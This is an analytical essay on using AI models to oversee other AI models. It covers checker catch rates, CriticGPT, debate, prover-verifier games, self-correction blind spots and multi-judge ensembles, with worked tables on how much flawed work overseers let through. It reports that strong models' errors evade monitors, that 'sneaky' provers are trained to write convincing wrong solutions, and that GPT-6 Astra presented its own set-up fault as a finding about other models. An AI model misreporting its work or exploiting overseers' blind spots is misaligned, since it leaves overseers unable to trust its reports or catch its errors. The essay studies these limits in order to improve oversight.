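Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them, by up to 7.6 points, so part of the problem was unfamiliarity, though stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. These judges also did about as well on the weaker models' answers as judges trained on those answers. Nearly all judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, which is a reason to be cautious about Kong and colleagues' result. However, Singh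 and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, and they labelled answers only by whether the final result was right.

A better experiment would compare two checkers made from the same model. One would be the original model with specialised prompts, and the other would be a copy trained on solutions that experts had marked. Both would get 12 calls per solution. The training solutions would come from certain authors and contain certain kinds of natural error, such as wrong calculations and misapplied theorems. The test would use only new problems and cover every combination of familiar or new authors with familiar kinds of error or new ones, such as missing cases.

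To keep either checker from winning just by being stricter, the researchers would adjust the number of votes so that both rejected the same share of sound solutions, say 10%, then compare how many flawed ones each caught. If the trained copy did better only on familiar authors and errors, it would have learned patterns specific to its training data. If the two did equally well throughout, training would have added little beyond what good prompts can elicit. If the trained copy also did better on new authors and new kinds of error, that would be strong evidence that training had given it an ability the original model lacked, or at least one that these prompts couldn't elicit.

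## What the gap means for overseeing AI with AI

Leike's plan for alignment research depends on people and models being able to judge work that other models produce. These overseers are valuable for the errors they catch. A good system produces mostly sound work, so an overseer that approved everything would nearly always be right but would catch no errors.

### What an overseer lets through

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are flawed. Its overseer catches half of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

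| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Flawed outputs | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| All outputs | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The overseer is right 88% of the time, which is worse than the 95% it would get by approving everything. But it reduces the share of accepted work that is flawed from 5% to 2.8% (25 / 880). It also raises 95 false alarms, so a person who reviewed all 120 rejected outputs would find nothing wrong with about four in five.

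Let p be the share of outputs that are flawed. As before, S is the share of sound outputs that the overseer accepts and F is the share of flawed ones that it catches. Then:

flawed share of accepted work = p(1 − F) / [p(1 − F) + (1 − p)S]

The next table varies F and keeps everything else the same.

| Share of flaws caught | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Accepted work still flawed | Rejections that are justified |
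|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 45 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 2.8% | 21% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 98% | 49 | 1 | 0.1% | 34% |

In the first row, the overseer rejects sound and flawed work at the same rate, so it does no better than rejecting outputs at random. False alarms affect the quality of the accepted work much less than missed flaws do. If the overseer in the second row raised no false alarms, the flawed share would fall only from 2.8% to 2.6%, though people would have 95 fewer sound outputs to review.

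F is hard to measure because a missed error leaves no record. One way to estimate it is to have an expert recheck a random sample of the accepted work. In the original example, a sample of 100 would contain about three flawed outputs, but the expert has to be able to recognise them. Another way is to plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches, but the result is misleading if the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

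### Better systems make subtler errors

The calculation treats F as a fixed property of the overseer, but F also depends on which model made the errors. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions, and also compared how many of each model's wrong solutions a checker caught. To make this comparison fair, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

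Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If 5% of outputs were flawed and the overseer wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ones, 1.8% of the accepted work would be flawed at the first rate and 4.6% at the second, which is only slightly better than the 5% with no overseer.

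Part of that drop may come from the checker and the stronger writer being from the same model family, since Lu and colleagues found that models judge related models more leniently. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all their checkers, in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as mathematics. The trend also held when they tested reasoning models.

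One reason may be that weak models' solutions often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without following the argument closely. When a strong model overlooks a case at the start, it tends to build a consistent solution on that mistake, so every later line looks fine.

A stronger system also makes fewer errors, so the work the overseer accepts may still be better. Suppose only 1% of the system's outputs are flawed, but the overseer catches only 20% of those. Out of 1,000 outputs, it catches 2 flawed ones, misses 8 and rejects 99 sound ones. The accepted work is 0.9% flawed, compared with 2.8% in the original example, but almost none of that improvement comes from the overseer. This is a problem if the few remaining errors are the serious ones.

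To measure directly how much an overseer helps, Zhou and colleagues discarded the solutions it rejected and calculated how many of the rest were right. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was only 2.5 points. Checking can therefore make up for much of a weak solver's disadvantage. The gain was smaller for the strongest solvers, whose errors GPT-4o more often missed.

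Using a better checker didn't solve this. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank when they judged strong models' solutions, and also on the hardest and easiest problems. In mathematics, neither checker improved the accuracy of strong models' work by more than about 10 points.

On easy problems, a checker's accuracy rose steadily with its own solving ability, then steeply once it could solve about 90% of them, whereas on hard problems its accuracy levelled off. An overseer that is only just as capable as the system it oversees is therefore likely to help least on hard problems, where people most need it. The experiments covered models up to about the level of GPT-4o and judged solutions by their final answers, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or to proofs.

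### CriticGPT and its successors

OpenAI was already worried about subtle errors in 2024. It trained ChatGPT partly on people's comparisons of different replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people don't notice a mistake, this training can reward it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to help people review code:

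1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor compares several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains CriticGPT to write critiques that score well.

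Inserting the bugs makes the critiques easier to rate, because the contractor knows what a good critique should mention. With ordinary code, the contractor might not know whether an obscure objection was right, or whether every critique had missed something serious.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked that the file's path began with those characters, which would also allow files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT flagged that users could get around the check with a similarly named folder, and suggested a safer check.

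CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. ChatGPT, without CriticGPT's special training, also caught more than the reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that some people could probably beat the models.

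Raters also preferred the models' critiques of inserted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. The result for naturally occurring bugs is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives 63% as the rate at which raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues estimate that, without CriticGPT's special training, a larger model would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT's detection rate. This is a rough extrapolation, but it fits the view that finding errors is partly a separate skill that needs its own training.

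CriticGPT's main weakness was that it also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could control how many objections it raised by writing several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

score = reward model's rating + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how much work it takes to investigate a false report.

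When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some of them but less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. But they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, so the reviewers mostly reduced false reports rather than finding more bugs. OpenAI also found that invented bugs sometimes led people to make labelling mistakes.

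CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated "flawless", and most of those examples weren't about code. But both main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so the main results don't show how often CriticGPT would report problems in correct code, which is what an overseer mostly sees.

More recent projects tend to use critics to improve the code directly. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trained a critic together with the code-writing model. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on six programming tests by 3.4 points over training the code-writing model alone. It also cut the program runs needed per solved task from 18.6 to 10.7. Only prompting a model to act as a reviewer did worse than training the code-writing model with no reviewer.

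*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) used critics with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to give larger coding agents general guidance rather than exact instructions. *Critique-Coder* (2025) turned 20% of a coding model's training data into exercises in judging solutions. All three projects measured success mainly by whether the resulting code worked. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a person with such a critic would notice more of the remaining faults.

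### Rejecting bad work for the wrong reason

An overseer can also reject a flawed output without having found the flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) that most research on AI oversight doesn't detect this because it scores only the verdict. The difference between how often an overseer rejects flawed outputs and how often it finds the flaw can be large, as GPT-5's marking of olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify showed.

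A wrong diagnosis does harm when someone acts on it, even if the verdict is right. Suppose a checker rightly rejects the student's solution to 3(x + 2) = 15 but places the error in line 2, where 3x + 2 = 15 correctly becomes 3x = 13. If the student changes only line 2, the original mistake in line 1 remains and the solution has a new one. An AI system that revises its work in response to a critic can go wrong in the same way.

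Misdiagnosis is a more serious problem in debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. Its supporters hope that false claims are easier to refute than to defend, so that honest arguments tend to win. Suppose a solution is wrong, but the debater criticizing it persuades the judge by attacking a line that is correct. The right side has won with a false objection, and training on that result would encourage similar objections, which could then defeat sound solutions.

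Recchia and colleagues describe another way debate could reward the wrong answer. A model may be good at predicting the next word of a technical document because it uses many small patterns it can't explain. If a less likely word is easier to defend, the model may do better in the debate by arguing for it.

In prover-verifier games, a powerful "prover" writes a solution that a weaker "verifier" has to check. In one version, researchers trained a helpful prover to write correct solutions and a "sneaky" one to write convincing wrong solutions, while the verifier learned to tell them apart. This made solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check, but slightly less accurate overall. If solutions to harder problems become less clear, researchers will need to know whether the helpful prover has also started using misleading arguments, and they can't learn that from the verifier's verdicts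 alone.

FindTheFlaws provides long solutions whose reasoning experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Its five collections cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. On some of the tasks, experts found the flaws better than the best models available in early 2025. The models also differed in how well they found flaws, so researchers can use a weaker model to judge a stronger one and test whether debate or critiques help the judge find the real error.

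### Whose errors a model catches

Companies may want to use the same model to produce work and to check it, since that is cheap and convenient. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. It gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same wrong working, once in the user's message and once as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue.

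Tsui compares how often the model reaches the correct answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Many of them would correct a user who claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, but leave the same claim uncorrected in their own reply.

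The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, because adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, since ordinary example conversations rarely show anyone correcting themselves partway through a reply. Reasoning models constantly correct themselves as they work, so they should have less of this weakness.

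The comparison varies both whose error it is and whether the model starts a new reply. A model answering a user can solve the problem afresh, while a model continuing its own reply has already committed to an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, the result suggests that having a model check finished work in a new conversation is better than expecting it to correct itself as it writes.

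Presenting a model's work to a second copy as if it were a user's may not help much with the mistakes models make on their own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made unprompted and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could recognise most of the planted errors once they looked, but a natural error often comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, which a second copy shares.

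Newer models also misjudge their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limits too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up.

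*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may rate its own output highly partly because that output is better. This can't justify the preference Epoch found, since the human work was better. Greater ability may not remove the bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and were sometimes more so.

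A prompt such as "Wait" can help when a model could recognise an error but doesn't look for it, though it is unlikely to help when the model's idea of good work is wrong. For example, a model that doesn't realise a chart is cluttered may both draw the chart and approve it. Catching that kind of error takes a checker with different standards or knowledge.

### Whether several checkers are enough

Optimists can reply that an overseer doesn't have to be one general-purpose model. A company could train specialised critics, give them tools, and combine verdicts from different developers' models. There is good evidence for each part. CriticGPT benefited from special training, running code helped models find inputs that made wrong programs fail, and combining votes from different prompts improved proof checking. Zhou and colleagues also cite work in which several weak checkers together performed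 almost as well as a strong one.

Using several judges helps less when they miss the same errors. The next table uses the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed. Each judge catches half of the flawed outputs and rejects 10% of the sound ones, and the judges' false alarms are independent.

| Arrangement | Flaws caught | False alarms | Accepted work still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25 | 95 | 2.8% |
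| Three judges with independent misses, two must object | 25 | 27 | 2.6% |
| Three judges with independent misses, one objection is enough | 44 | 257 | 0.9% |
| Three judges that miss the same flaws, one objection is enough | 25 | 257 | 3.5% |
| Three judges with independent misses, and a tool that dismisses every false objection | 44 | 0 | 0.7% |

A majority vote removes most false alarms but catches no more flaws, because each judge is as likely to miss a flaw as to catch it. Rejecting work whenever any judge objects catches many more flaws, as long as the judges miss different ones. If they all miss the same flaws, the extra judges only reject more sound work, which leaves a slightly larger share of flawed work among what is accepted than with one judge.

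Judges are not necessarily independent just because they are separate models. Their developers may have trained them on similar data, and a strong system's consistent, well-written errors may fool all of them. A company can test this by giving the judges outputs with known natural errors. If three judges each miss half of the errors independently, about one error in eight should get past all three. If a third of the errors get past all three, adding more judges of the same kind will help much less than it would if they were independent.

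The last row shows why the optimists' case is strongest for programming, where a computer can test each objection by running the program. For a research plan or an informal proof, a person usually has to settle each objection. With one judge, that person reads the 120 rejected outputs instead of all 1,000, but never sees the 25 flawed outputs that the judge accepted.
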